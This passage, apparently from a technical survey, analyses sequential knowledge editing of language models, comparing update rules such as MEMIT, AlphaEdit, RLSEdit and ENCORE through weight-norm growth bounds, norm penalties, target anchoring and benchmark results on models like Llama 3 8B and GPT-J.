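||W_T - W0|| ≤ (1 / ln) ||sum over t of (V_t - W0 K_t) K_t^T||

sqrt(tr((W_T - W0) C (W_T - W0)^T)) ≤ (1 / sqrt(lp)) × sum over t of ||R_t||

The first bound follows directly from the normal equation, because no eigenvalue of A_T is below ln. The second comes from bounding how much each batch can change the preserved outputs and adding up the changes. Both bounds can grow in proportion to the number of edits, so neither guarantees that the matrix converges.

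A stronger limit comes from treating the whole stream as one batch, which the recursion allows. The earlier bound for a single batch then gives

lp tr((W_T - W0) C (W_T - W0)^T) + ln ||W_T - W0||^2 ≤ (1/4) × sum over t of ||V_t - W0 K_t||^2

Wang and colleagues prove a version without the factor of 1/4 by comparing the objective at W_T with its value at W0. Suppose every edit has a residual of length p, measured from the original output. The distance from W0 is then at most p sqrt(T) / (2 sqrt(ln)). If the penalty applies only to individual steps, and each step's residual has length p, the step limits add up to p T / (2 sqrt(ln)). At 10,000 edits, the second limit is 100 times the first.

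The penalties lose influence as the stream gets longer, because the sum of editing errors gains terms while lp and ln stay fixed. By the earlier rough estimate for Llama 3 8B, an output penalty of 20,000 adds about 18 along an average direction, while 10,000 edited keys add about 9 and 100,000 would add about 90. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed strengths, the solution converges to an unpenalised fit to the stream. To keep the pull towards W0 constant, λ^2 would have to grow in proportion to the number of edits. Their proof assumes that the averages of the edited keys' products converge, which may not hold if the edits keep changing subject.

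### Three update rules and their growth bounds

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to make edits one at a time:

- **Ignoring past edits** (history-agnostic, HA) applies the ordinary update to the current matrix, as MEMIT does when a researcher simply runs it again.
- **Penalising changes at past keys** (history-regularised, HR) adds k k^T for every earlier key to the matrix being inverted, as AlphaEdit does.
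- **Reproducing the batch solution** (batch-equivalent, BE) gives, after every edit, the matrix that one joint solution for all the edits so far would give.

They assume that no key is longer than Ck and no residual longer than Cr. They also assume that the average of k k^T over keys has no eigenvalue below some positive constant α. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of K0 K0^T. The weight norm ||W_t|| then exceeds ||W0|| by at most:

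| Rule | Bound after t edits | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring past edits | t × Cr / (2 sqrt(m)) | Linear |
| Penalising changes at past keys | (Cr Ck / α) × (1 + log t) | Logarithmic |
| Reproducing the batch solution | Cr Ck / α | Constant |

The proof of the linear bound rescales the key so that each step contains the factor g / (1 + g^2), which never exceeds one half. The same constant therefore bounds every step, so the bound on t steps grows linearly with t. A norm penalty would replace m with m + ln, which reduces the slope of the bound but leaves it linear.

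The logarithmic bound holds because each edit adds another key to the matrix being inverted. After s edits, the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is at least s α, so the size of step s is at most Cr Ck / (s α). Since 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t is at most 1 + log t, the sizes of the first t steps add up to at most (Cr Ck / α)(1 + log t).

The constant bound comes from the batch formula R K^T A_t^-1, where R and K contain all t edits. The norms of R and K each grow no faster than sqrt(t), and the norm of A_t^-1 shrinks as 1/t, so the factors of t cancel.

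The assumption about α is strong, because the average of k k^T over t edited keys cannot have a positive smallest eigenvalue until there are at least as many edits as entries in a key. Keys in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J have more than 14,000 entries, whereas the experiments stop at 10,000 edits. The logarithmic and constant bounds are therefore proved only for longer streams than Liu and colleagues tested on these models. The square-root limit does not need this assumption, so it is a better guide to shorter streams.

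### What separates the rules

Liu and colleagues use a single-weight model to show that the bounds are tight. Every key, including the one preserved key, is 1, and every residual is r. After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by 5,000 r under the first rule, about 8.8 r under the second and slightly less than r under the third.

This example depends on which output r is measured from. Under the first two rules, each new target lies r beyond the current output, so the target moves further away each time the weight changes. Under the third, each target lies r beyond the original output, so it stays fixed. If all three rules used this fixed target, the first would also converge to it, and the second would match the third at every step.

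The last point holds in general. Written out, the batch-equivalent step is

W_t = W_(t-1) + (W0 k_t + r_t - W_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T A_t^-1

The first bracketed expression is the target value minus the current output, the residual AlphaEdit uses. So, given the same keys and targets, penalising changes at past keys already produces the batch solution. In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) establish an equivalence of this kind between one-time and sequential editing, starting from AlphaEdit. They then extend the equivalence to other editing objectives and attribute stable editing to it.

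In practice, the keys and targets differ between methods. Liu and colleagues compute them with the original weights, which they keep in memory, whereas an ordinary sequential editor finds each new target with the model as edited so far.

### The test with 10,000 single edits

Liu and colleagues built all three versions of each method (MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit) and applied 10,000 edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top answer. The versions that ignored past edits usually failed within a few hundred edits, while those that penalised changes at past keys lasted for thousands. In MEMIT with this penalty, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and editing success and sentiment classification performance fell at the same time.

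The batch-equivalent versions lasted the full 10,000 edits. For MEMIT-BE on Qwen3 8B with CounterFact, the results were:

| Measure | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing success | 98.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Success on paraphrases | 54.4% | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment classification (SST) | 83.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
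| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 193 | 212 |
| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 202 | 214 |

The locality scores are low partly because the test requires the original answer to remain the top answer. On Llama 3 8B, even methods that don't change the model's weights scored no more than 21.6%. On zsRE, MEMIT-BE's success fell from 94.8% to 90.9% over the same range, while its locality fell only from 38.2% to 37.2%.

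The norm in layer 4 grew by a quarter and had not levelled off. If the accumulated change is roughly perpendicular to the original weights, their squared norms add, so increases in the layer's squared norm reflect growth in the change. The layer's squared norm rose by about 2,400 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits and by about 1,300 between 9,000 and 10,000. The growth is slowing, but it looks more like the square-root limit than the constant one.

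Liu and colleagues also compared MEMIT-BE with HSE, another method that takes the keys of past edits into account. After 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, success was 96.4% for MEMIT-BE and 64.6% for HSE. On GPT-J the figures were 98.0% and 81.0%.

Another approach computes an ordinary update and then trims it. RECT, for example, sets the smallest entries of each change to zero. Trimming does not lengthen a step, so the bound for the underlying rule still applies, but trimming does not improve the rate of growth. Liu and colleagues added four such methods to the version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits, and trimming delayed its failure by only a few hundred edits.

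### Rounding errors in the recursion

The batch-equivalent recursion matches the batch solution only in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues tried three implementations in 32-bit precision on Qwen3 8B:

| Implementation | CounterFact success, 2,000 edits | CounterFact success, 10,000 edits | zsRE success, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update both the inverse and the weights recursively | 95.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% |
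| Recompute the inverse, update the weights recursively | 96.9% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Keep running sums, solve afresh from W0 | 97.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Batch solution | 97.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

The version that needs the least computation loses ten percentage points on CounterFact to rounding error alone. It also makes the method fast. With it, 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B took 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. About 8 hours of each run went into finding keys and target values. Solving afresh from W0 is accurate but requires working with the full d × d matrix at every edit.

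RLSEdit uses the same kind of recursion but is probably less exposed to this problem. Wang and colleagues made their 10,000 edits in batches of 100, so the recursion ran only 100 times. On Llama 3 8B, the norm penalty also limits how far the inverse can magnify errors. They suggest storing and updating a triangular factor of A_t instead of the inverse for greater stability.

These results all rely on separate editing objectives for each layer, because the equivalence fails when changing one layer alters the keys of the next.

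### Exponential growth

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* that repeated editing can make the weight norm grow exponentially, a more pessimistic conclusion than the linear bound.

Their derivation starts with exact edits and C = I, so that D = (v - W k) k^T / ||k||^2. Such an edit replaces the part of the matrix that acts along k and leaves the rest alone. That part contributes ||W k||^2 / ||k||^2 to the squared norm, so after edit n

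||W_n||^2 = ||W_(n-1)||^2 + (||v||^2 - ||W_(n-1) k||^2) / ||k||^2

The norm grows whenever the target value is longer than the output it replaces. To turn this into a growth rate, they rely on three regularities that they measured at checkpoints during editing:

- The average of 1 / ||k||^2 stays close to a constant, κ.
- The average squared length of the current output is about a_old ||W||^2 + b_old.
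- The average squared length of the target value is about a_new ||W||^2 + b_new, with a_new greater than a_old.

Substituting these into the identity gives

average ||W_n||^2 ≈ (1 + κ (a_new - a_old)) × average ||W_(n-1)||^2 + a constant

The factor in front is greater than 1, so the squared norm grows exponentially. In sequential MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly.

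For a general second-moment matrix C, the same argument applies with W C^(1/2) in place of W. The squared norm of that matrix is tr(W C W^T), the average squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text. Under MEMIT's C-weighted norm, therefore, the typical size of the layer's output grows exponentially.

The important assumption is that target values lengthen faster than outputs as the weights grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues fitted this relation to data rather than deriving it. It probably arises because the search for a target starts from the model's current output and adds a correction. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so when the stream's vectors are longer, the correction must be longer to have the same effect.

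A penalty on each step does not remove this feedback. With the norm penalty alone, the identity still holds if v is the output the edit attains instead of the full target. A partial edit lengthens the output less, so the growth factor is smaller, but the norm still grows exponentially if the corrections grow in proportion to the weights.

### Reconciling the two results

The linear bound treats Cr as a constant. Its proof limits each step to ||r_t|| / (2 sqrt(m)), and the sum is linear only if the residuals stay the same size. If residuals instead grow with the weights, so that a step can be as large as a fixed fraction f of the current norm, the same inequality gives

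||W_t|| ≤ (1 + f) ||W_(t-1)||

and this allows exponential growth. With f = 0.001, the norm after 10,000 edits could be about 22,000 times the original, whereas steps that stay at 0.1% of the original norm could make it at most 11 times as large. Liu and colleagues note that the limits on keys and residuals can scale with the weights, and they use this to explain the explosive growth they saw shortly before models collapsed.

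The logarithmic bound weakens in the same way. If step s is limited to f / s times the current norm, multiplying the growth factors over t steps gives total growth of up to about t^f, which is much slower than exponential but faster than logarithmic. For the batch-equivalent rule, Liu and colleagues compute keys and residuals with the original weights, so these don't depend on how far the matrix has moved and Cr is constant.

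One of their results suggests that editing can remain stable without fixed targets. They tested a variant that edits the layers in turn and finds the targets with the edited model, and it still achieved 93.8% success on CounterFact after 10,000 edits to Qwen3 8B.

### Anchoring the norm of the target

Liu, Zhu and colleagues leave the source of the targets alone and control their length. Before editing, they find target values for 1,000 random facts in the original model and take the root mean square of their lengths, τ. This is about 5.3 for Llama 3 8B and 63 for GPT-J. During editing, they rescale every new target to length τ without changing its direction:

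v becomes τ v / ||v||

This sets a_new to zero and b_new to τ^2. The growth factor becomes 1 - κ a_old, which lay between 0 and 1 in their measurements, so the average squared norm approaches (τ^2 - b_old) / a_old. If the weights grow too large, the norm of the current output exceeds τ, and the next edit shrinks them.

The rescaling does little harm to individual edits. For 1,000 separate MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the overall CounterFact score rose slightly, from 88.5 to 89.2. On the quarter of edits that the rescaling shortened most, the score fell from 93.0 to 91.8. The exact length also makes little difference. AlphaEdit's score on Llama 3 8B after 4,000 edits varied by less than one point with anchors between 4.6 and 6.0.

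On long streams, it made a much larger difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues define collapse as the first checkpoint at which the overall score is 60 or lower. On the full CounterFact stream of 20,877 single edits, it occurred at:

| Model | Method | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3 8B | RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse |
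| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J | RECT | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 17,000 | No collapse |

MEMIT still collapses with anchored targets, so controlling target length is not enough to keep a model usable. Its update ignores the keys of earlier edits, and later edits can overwrite those edits even if the weights stay small. AlphaEdit penalises changes at those keys, and with anchored targets neither model collapsed at any point in the stream.

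## Tests of the norm penalty over thousands of edits

AlphaEdit also has a norm penalty, so the penalty on past keys may not be the only reason it is stable with anchored targets. Three groups have measured the norm penalty's effect. One added it to MEMIT, one removed it from RLSEdit, and one varied its strength in AlphaEdit.

| Test | Models | CounterFact edits | Batch size | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
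| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 100 | Norm penalty and early stopping, added to MEMIT |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 100 | Norm penalty, removed from RLSEdit |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B | 975 | 100 | Projector, threshold and norm penalty in AlphaEdit |

Gupta's and Yang's groups use the pairwise success test, so a collapsed model that favours neither answer scores about 50% on efficacy, generalisation and specificity. An overall score of 50 therefore means the model has collapsed.

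### Norm growth and the residual stream

Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. The norms of the edited matrices rose with every batch. After 10,000 edits they were more than ten times their original values, whereas with AlphaEdit they doubled.

To see how this affects the model, they ran 30,000 Wikipedia examples through it and measured the lengths of the vectors that make up the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 65 of these vectors, one from the input embedding and two from each of the 32 layers. Before editing, the vectors from the edited feed-forward blocks accounted for less than 4% of the total length. After editing with MEMIT, they accounted for 85%, with almost 40% from layer 8 alone. With AlphaEdit, layer 8's share rose from 1% to 7%.

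Gupta and colleagues attribute the loss of general abilities to this change. The final state of the stream is the sum of all 65 vectors, so if a few of them keep growing, the sum points increasingly in their direction. The normalising step before the output rescales the sum without changing the vectors' relative contributions. They argue that the growth at first helps edits succeed, because the edited layers can override the rest of the model, which they call "importance hacking". In their view, the growth later obscures information from other layers that unrelated tasks need.

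The shares also imply that the weight norm is a poor measure of a layer's influence. A rise from 4% to 85% means that the edited layers' outputs grew about 136-fold relative to everything else, far more than the roughly tenfold growth expected from the matrices. With AlphaEdit, the norm doubled while layer 8's output grew at least sevenfold in relative terms. The accumulated change may act mostly along directions that ordinary text uses, or the other vectors may have shrunk.

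*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the activation vectors produced after the edited layers get shorter as edits accumulate. If these vectors are the outputs of later blocks, the finding fits Gupta and colleagues' account and explains part of the 136-fold change. If they are the whole residual stream, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edited layers' outputs dominate the stream. The same paper reports norm growth when ordinary fine-tuning is confined to a few layers, so the growth is not specific to least-squares editing.

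### Stopping the target search early

ENCORE combines the norm penalty with a change to the search for target values. The usual search runs for 20 steps of gradient descent or until the loss falls below a threshold. By the end of the search, the model gives the new answer an average probability of 95% to 100%. After the weight update, Llama 3 8B still gives edited facts a probability of 79% on average, compared with 49% for facts it learned in pretraining.

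Gupta and colleagues stop the search once the new answer is the most probable next token after each random prefix. In some settings, they then run up to five more steps. Stopping early lowers the average probability of an edited fact in Llama 3 8B to 41% and cuts the time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

The published version, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, gives these overall scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits. It contains two results for the combination, which the table shows as ranges:

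| Version of MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Fluency, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 74.2 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 373 |
| Early stopping | 74.3 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 467 |
| Norm penalty | 74.5 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 367 |
| Both | 74.8–75.3 | 74.0–76.0 | 73.0–73.7 | 524–536 |

(For GPT-2 XL with early stopping, the paper prints 72.3, but the three scores it lists have a harmonic mean of 74.3.)

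The norm penalty made the largest difference on Llama 3 8B, where plain MEMIT had collapsed. Efficacy rose from 49.7% to 85.7%, generalisation from 49.3% to 77.1% and specificity from 51.3% to 58.5%. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had not collapsed and neither remedy helped much. Specificity was 58% to 60% in every version, compared with about 78% for the unedited model, so even the best version considerably damaged neighbouring facts.

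Fluency did not recover with the norm penalty alone. The score of 367 indicates very repetitive text; by comparison, MEMIT's edits to GPT-J left fluency at 620. The penalised model preferred the right answer in most comparisons but could not write normally about the edited subjects. Early stopping was also needed, and even then fluency stayed below 540.

Gupta and colleagues tested the models' general abilities every 1,000 edits on six tasks, with 100 questions per task. On Llama 2 7B, the norm penalty accounted for most of the improvement over plain MEMIT on these tasks, although early stopping gave the better editing score. Llama 3 8B kept its original performance through all 10,000 edits only with both the norm penalty and early stopping.

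### How far the gain depends on the setting

Gupta and colleagues also combined early stopping with RECT and with PRUNE, which shrinks an update's largest singular values. Adding the norm penalty to these combinations gave mixed results:

| Method, with early stopping | Llama 2 7B, without penalty | Llama 2 7B, with penalty | Llama 3 8B, without penalty | Llama 3 8B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
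| MEMIT | 77.4 | 74.0 | 62.2 | 73.0 |
| RECT | 77.8 | 72.6 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| PRUNE | 76.9 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

The penalty lowered the overall score in four of the six comparisons. Both gains were on Llama 3 8B, in cases where the model was still doing badly. The highest Llama 3 8B score in this table comes from PRUNE without a norm penalty.

The smaller differences, such as losses of three or four points, may be noise, but a gain of ten points is probably real. For early stopping alone on Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues reported 57.2 in their preprint and 62.2 in the published version, and they gave no averages over repeated runs.

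Larger batches reduce the gain. The number of edits is always 10,000, so a larger batch means fewer successive updates:

| Batch size | Updates | MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | Both remedies, Llama 2 7B | MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | Both remedies, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 50.2 | 73.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 73.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 63.6 | 74.2 |

With ten large updates, the remedies barely helped on Llama 2 7B. This suggests they mostly counter damage that builds up from one update to the next.

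The results also depend on which facts are edited. On zsRE, plain MEMIT reached 96.5% efficacy in Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits, and the norm penalty lowered this to 90.4%. In Llama 2 7B, the penalty raised efficacy from 79.5% to 88.7%. The penalty therefore helps where the unpenalised method is failing and otherwise weakens the edits, as expected from its effect on the attained fraction.

The norm penalty also did not help EMMET. On Llama 2 7B, EMMET's overall score fell from 76.3 to 74.1 with a penalty strength of 20 and to 72.6 with a strength of 100. The edited model's general abilities were worse than the baseline at 20 and about the same at 100. Gupta and colleagues give no theoretical reason for the difference from MEMIT. They also report little benefit from adding the penalty to AlphaEdit, which already has one.

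### What the ENCORE comparison leaves open

For Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues set ln to 20 and left lp at 15,000. By the earlier rough estimate, the output penalty then has a strength of about 13 along an average direction and 3 in the least used fifth of directions, if it applies to the average over preserved keys as in MEMIT. The norm penalty adds 20 in every direction, raising these values to about 33 and 23. It therefore made the edits smaller and changed their direction. A run with a larger output penalty and no norm penalty, matched for attained fraction, would show whether the improvement requires a norm penalty or only smaller edits.

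The text is also unclear about which weights the penalty refers to after the first batch. The reference point must move to the current matrix at each batch, so ENCORE penalises the size of each step, not the total distance from the original model. Gupta and colleagues write that the penalty is on change from the original weight values, which they call W0, but their formula has no term that pulls the accumulated change back. If W0 were the matrix from before all editing, only the last 100 edits would remain in place, and efficacy over all 10,000 edits could not have reached the 88.8% measured in the better of the two combined runs.

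### RLSEdit with and without the penalty

RLSEdit does penalise the total distance, and it keeps every past edit in the objective. Wang and colleagues averaged its CounterFact scores over three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 616 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 490 |
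| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 323 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 626 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 624 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 532 |

When Wang and colleagues removed the norm penalty on Llama 3 8B, efficacy fell from 89.9% to 87.0% and the other scores fell slightly. Part of this drop may come from the output penalty, since they report a different setting for it in each run (μ = 20,000 in the main run and 12,000 without the norm penalty). On Qwen2.5 7B, they got the best results without a norm penalty, and the table's scores for this model come from that version.

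The norm penalty thus accounts for little of RLSEdit's advantage. Even without it, RLSEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 20 points higher than AlphaEdit's, and AlphaEdit has a norm penalty. RLSEdit probably gains more from keeping past edits in the objective and from the output penalty. Wang and colleagues found that removing the output penalty can make the linear system ill-conditioned over a long stream of edits.

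RLSEdit also did better than the other methods on language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and programming as edits accumulated. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one Python exercise, in which the model must write a program to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The model edited with AlphaEdit solved it after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 its program used "at most" instead of "less than", after 8,000 its program compared numbers with themselves, and after 10,000 the model produced almost nothing. The model edited with RLSEdit wrote a correct program every time.

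Older edits still lost efficacy. After all 10,000 edits, efficacy was 71.2% on the first 500 and 81.3% on the first 4,000. The objective weights every edit equally, so an exact solution for a single layer should not favour recent ones. Presumably the stored information about old edits goes out of date, because the keys and targets come from the model as it was when each edit arrived.

### AlphaEdit's penalty as a numerical safeguard

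Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's projector contributes little. They then kept the projector and varied the norm penalty from 10^-5 to 10 on Llama 3 8B. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity all collapsed when the penalty was small and recovered as it grew.

They describe the penalty as the main control knob, but within the working range it made little difference:

| Norm penalty | Llama 3 8B, average score | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
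|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| 0.1 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 83.0 |
| 0.01 | 88.5 | 77.1 | 83.0 |
| 0.001 | 88.5 | 75.8 | 83.1 |

These scores are plain averages of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so they are higher than the harmonic means above. A thousandfold change in the penalty's strength moved the score by at most 1.6 points. On Llama 3 8B, specificity even improved slightly as the penalty weakened, from 73.3% to 75.0%.

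The sizes of the updates show the lower limit of the penalty's working range. At a strength of 10^-5, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the stream of edits. At 10^-4 they spiked and fell back, and from 10^-3 upwards they stayed bounded. Keeping the penalty above a minimum strength seems to matter more than its exact value.

Rounding error may explain why the threshold lies there. For a first batch of 100 edits, the earlier estimate put the condition number of AlphaEdit's system below about 126 at ln = 10. The bound rises to 1.25 million at 10^-3, 12.5 million at 10^-4 and 125 million at 10^-5. Yang and colleagues computed their edits in 32-bit arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits, and the bound passes that limit just where the updates become unstable.

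A weak penalty also permits larger steps in exact arithmetic. The earlier bound on a step's norm rises from 0.16 ||R|| at ln = 10 to 158 ||R|| at ln = 10^-5. Repeating the sweep in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much of the instability comes from rounding.

The same reasoning applies to the ENCORE paper, where Gupta and colleagues removed AlphaEdit's norm penalty and found that efficacy, generalisation and specificity all fell to exactly zero on both Llama models. The weight norm grew so fast that it overflowed after three batches (300 edits). They take this as evidence that norm growth is harmful. But without the penalty, the matrix that AlphaEdit has to invert has no inverse, so the computation was bound to fail, whatever effect a large norm has on a working model.

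The reported output also points to a numerical failure. Llama 3 8B repeated an exclamation mark, and Llama 2 7B produced its unknown-word token. Each token is the first entry in its model's vocabulary, which software typically selects when the model's scores are no longer valid numbers.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version without the projector, using a plain norm penalty of 10^-3 and the usual penalty on changing outputs at past keys. On Llama 3 8B, it reached 99.9% efficacy, 91.0% generalisation and 72.2% specificity. AlphaEdit with the same norm penalty scored 99.9%, 90.8% and 75.0%. The projector appears to add almost three points of specificity, which is more than expected given how little the scores had changed when it was switched off. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since AlphaEdit's specificity varied by only about 0.3 points between random seeds.

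All of these tests included the penalty on past keys. MEMIT, which has neither that penalty nor a norm penalty, was already at chance on Llama 3 8B after the same 975 edits. It is therefore still unknown how much of AlphaEdit's advantage comes from the penalty on past keys.

### Why the three sets of scores do not rank the methods

AlphaEdit appears in all three papers, and its efficacy on Llama 3 8B depends heavily on the set-up:

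| Test | Edits | Batch size | AlphaEdit efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* | 10,000 | 10 | 57.8% |
| Same | 10,000 | 100 | 72.7% |
| Same | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 66.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 975 | 100 | 99.8% |

The difference for MEMIT on zsRE is much larger. Gupta's group reports 96.5% efficacy on Llama 3 8B and Wang's group reports 1.0%, although both edited layers 4 to 8 in batches of 100 and describe streams of 10,000 edits. ENCORE and RLSEdit have similar CounterFact efficacy on this model, 88.8% and 89.9%, but we can't tell from these scores which is better when results differ this much between laboratories.

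### Does norm growth cause the damage?

Gupta and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, and adding the penalty improved results on Llama 3 8B. However, the penalty also shrinks each step, changes the step's direction and improves the conditioning of the system, so the improvement can't be attributed to the norm alone.

The reason early stopping helps is similarly unclear. It acts on the target values and has no explicit term for the weights, yet it reduced MEMIT's norm growth on Llama 3 8B from more than tenfold to about threefold. It may have helped by limiting the norm, or smaller corrections may interfere less with everything else the layer does, with slower norm growth as a side effect.

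A model can fail without much norm growth, as MEMIT with anchored targets did in Liu and colleagues' tests in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. But it may have failed mostly because new edits overwrote old ones, whereas Gupta and colleagues' mechanism concerns the loss of general abilities.

Orthogonal matrices give a simpler example of why a stable norm and condition number do not prove that an edited model still works. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) attributes the decline of edited models to growth in both the norm and the condition number of the edited matrix. In a simulation, repeatedly multiplying the matrix by random orthogonal matrices avoided both kinds of growth, which is guaranteed because orthogonal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors. But a random rotation of the layer's outputs would scramble what the layer contributes to the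 residual stream.

The norm can also grow with little or no harm. Rescaling an entry of the key in a Llama model, as in the earlier example, changes the weight norm but not the outputs. In Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent MEMIT run, one layer's norm rose by a quarter while the general knowledge score fell by only two points.

Alternatively, the norm growth and the damage may both come from interference with the directions that the original matrix amplifies most. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) introduces REVIVE, which protects these dominant singular directions. Over 10,000 edits to GPT-J, REVIVE also suppressed norm growth. This result is consistent with a common cause, but also with REVIVE having limited the damage by keeping the norm down.

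Norm growth probably does harm in extreme cases such as MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, where a few layers supply 85% of the stream. At lower levels, it may mainly indicate how much conflicting change has accumulated. Two results support this view. Editing scores recovered although fluency did not, and RLSEdit succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B without a norm penalty.

Two experiments that Gupta and colleagues do not report would test the causal claim more directly. One is to enlarge the relevant matrices in an unedited model and measure its general abilities. If nothing else in the stream changed, multiplying the matrices by ten would raise their outputs' share of it from 4% to about 29%, and reaching 85% would take a factor of about 136. The other is to shrink the matrices of a collapsed model back to their original norms. If the model's abilities returned, the main problem would be the size of the outputs.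 Otherwise, the edits would have damaged what the layers compute.

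## Choosing penalty strengths, per edit and per weight

These tests used norm penalties from 0.00001 to 20, while output penalties are usually near 15,000. The two strengths have different units, and neither carries over directly to another model or batch size.

### The units of each strength

When C is an average over preserved keys, the output penalty is lp times the average squared change in those keys' outputs. lp therefore acts as a number of typical keys, each counting as much as one edit. MEMIT usually sets lp to 15,000, which weighs 15,000 such keys against the edits in the batch.

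A fixed lp therefore has less weight relative to the edits in a larger batch. With lp = 15,000, there are 150 preserved keys per edit in a batch of 100, but only 1.5 in a batch of 10,000. If the residuals have equal lengths, the earlier limit on output drift, ||R||^2 / (4 lp), is a hundred times higher for the larger batch. Raising lp in proportion to the batch size would keep the limit constant but greatly weaken the edits. In GPT-J, an average key that overlaps with no other edit would attain about 1% of its residual instead of 52%.

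The norm penalty ln is in units of squared key length. If every key in a layer doubled in length and the matrix halved, ln would have to quadruple to produce the same edit. Dividing ln by the average eigenvalue of C converts it into an equivalent number of preserved keys. By the earlier rough estimate for Llama 3 8B, that average is 0.0009, so a norm penalty of 1 penalises a change along an average direction as much as preserving 1,100 keys does.

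| Method and model | lp | ln | ln as a number of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 15,000 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ENCORE, Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 20 | 22,000 |
| RLSEdit, Llama 3 8B (probable reading) | 20,000 | 3 | 3,300 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Infinite on a few dozen directions | 1 or 10 | 1,100 or 11,000 |

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also defines C as an average, so its lp has the same unit as MEMIT's. The method edits low layers at the subject's last token and high layers at the prompt's last token. The keys at these two positions differ, so a penalty strength that suits one group of layers may not suit the other.

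If a paper sums over preserved keys instead of averaging over them, cutting the sample from 44 million keys to 64,000 would weaken the output penalty almost 700-fold, even if the published setting stayed the same.

Meng and colleagues varied lp for MEMIT. As lp increased, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalisation fell. The overall score peaked near lp = 10,000, which reflects the lenient pairwise tests and the equal weight the score gives its three parts. For their fine-tuning baseline, they found that the best weight decay depends strongly on the number of edits, and they tuned it only for 10,000 edits.

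### Estimating the second-moment matrix

On one GPU, collecting MEMIT's usual 44 million keys takes about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama 2 7B. At the same speed, the much smaller sample that Gupta and colleagues recommend would take about 80 seconds per layer for GPT-J.

Their results for single MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL show why an invertible matrix is not enough:

| Preserved keys, as a multiple of key length | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
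|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 91.3 | 71.5 | 85.7 |
| 10 | 98.4 | 90.2 | 72.8 | 85.8 |
| Full sample | 97.2 | 86.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 |

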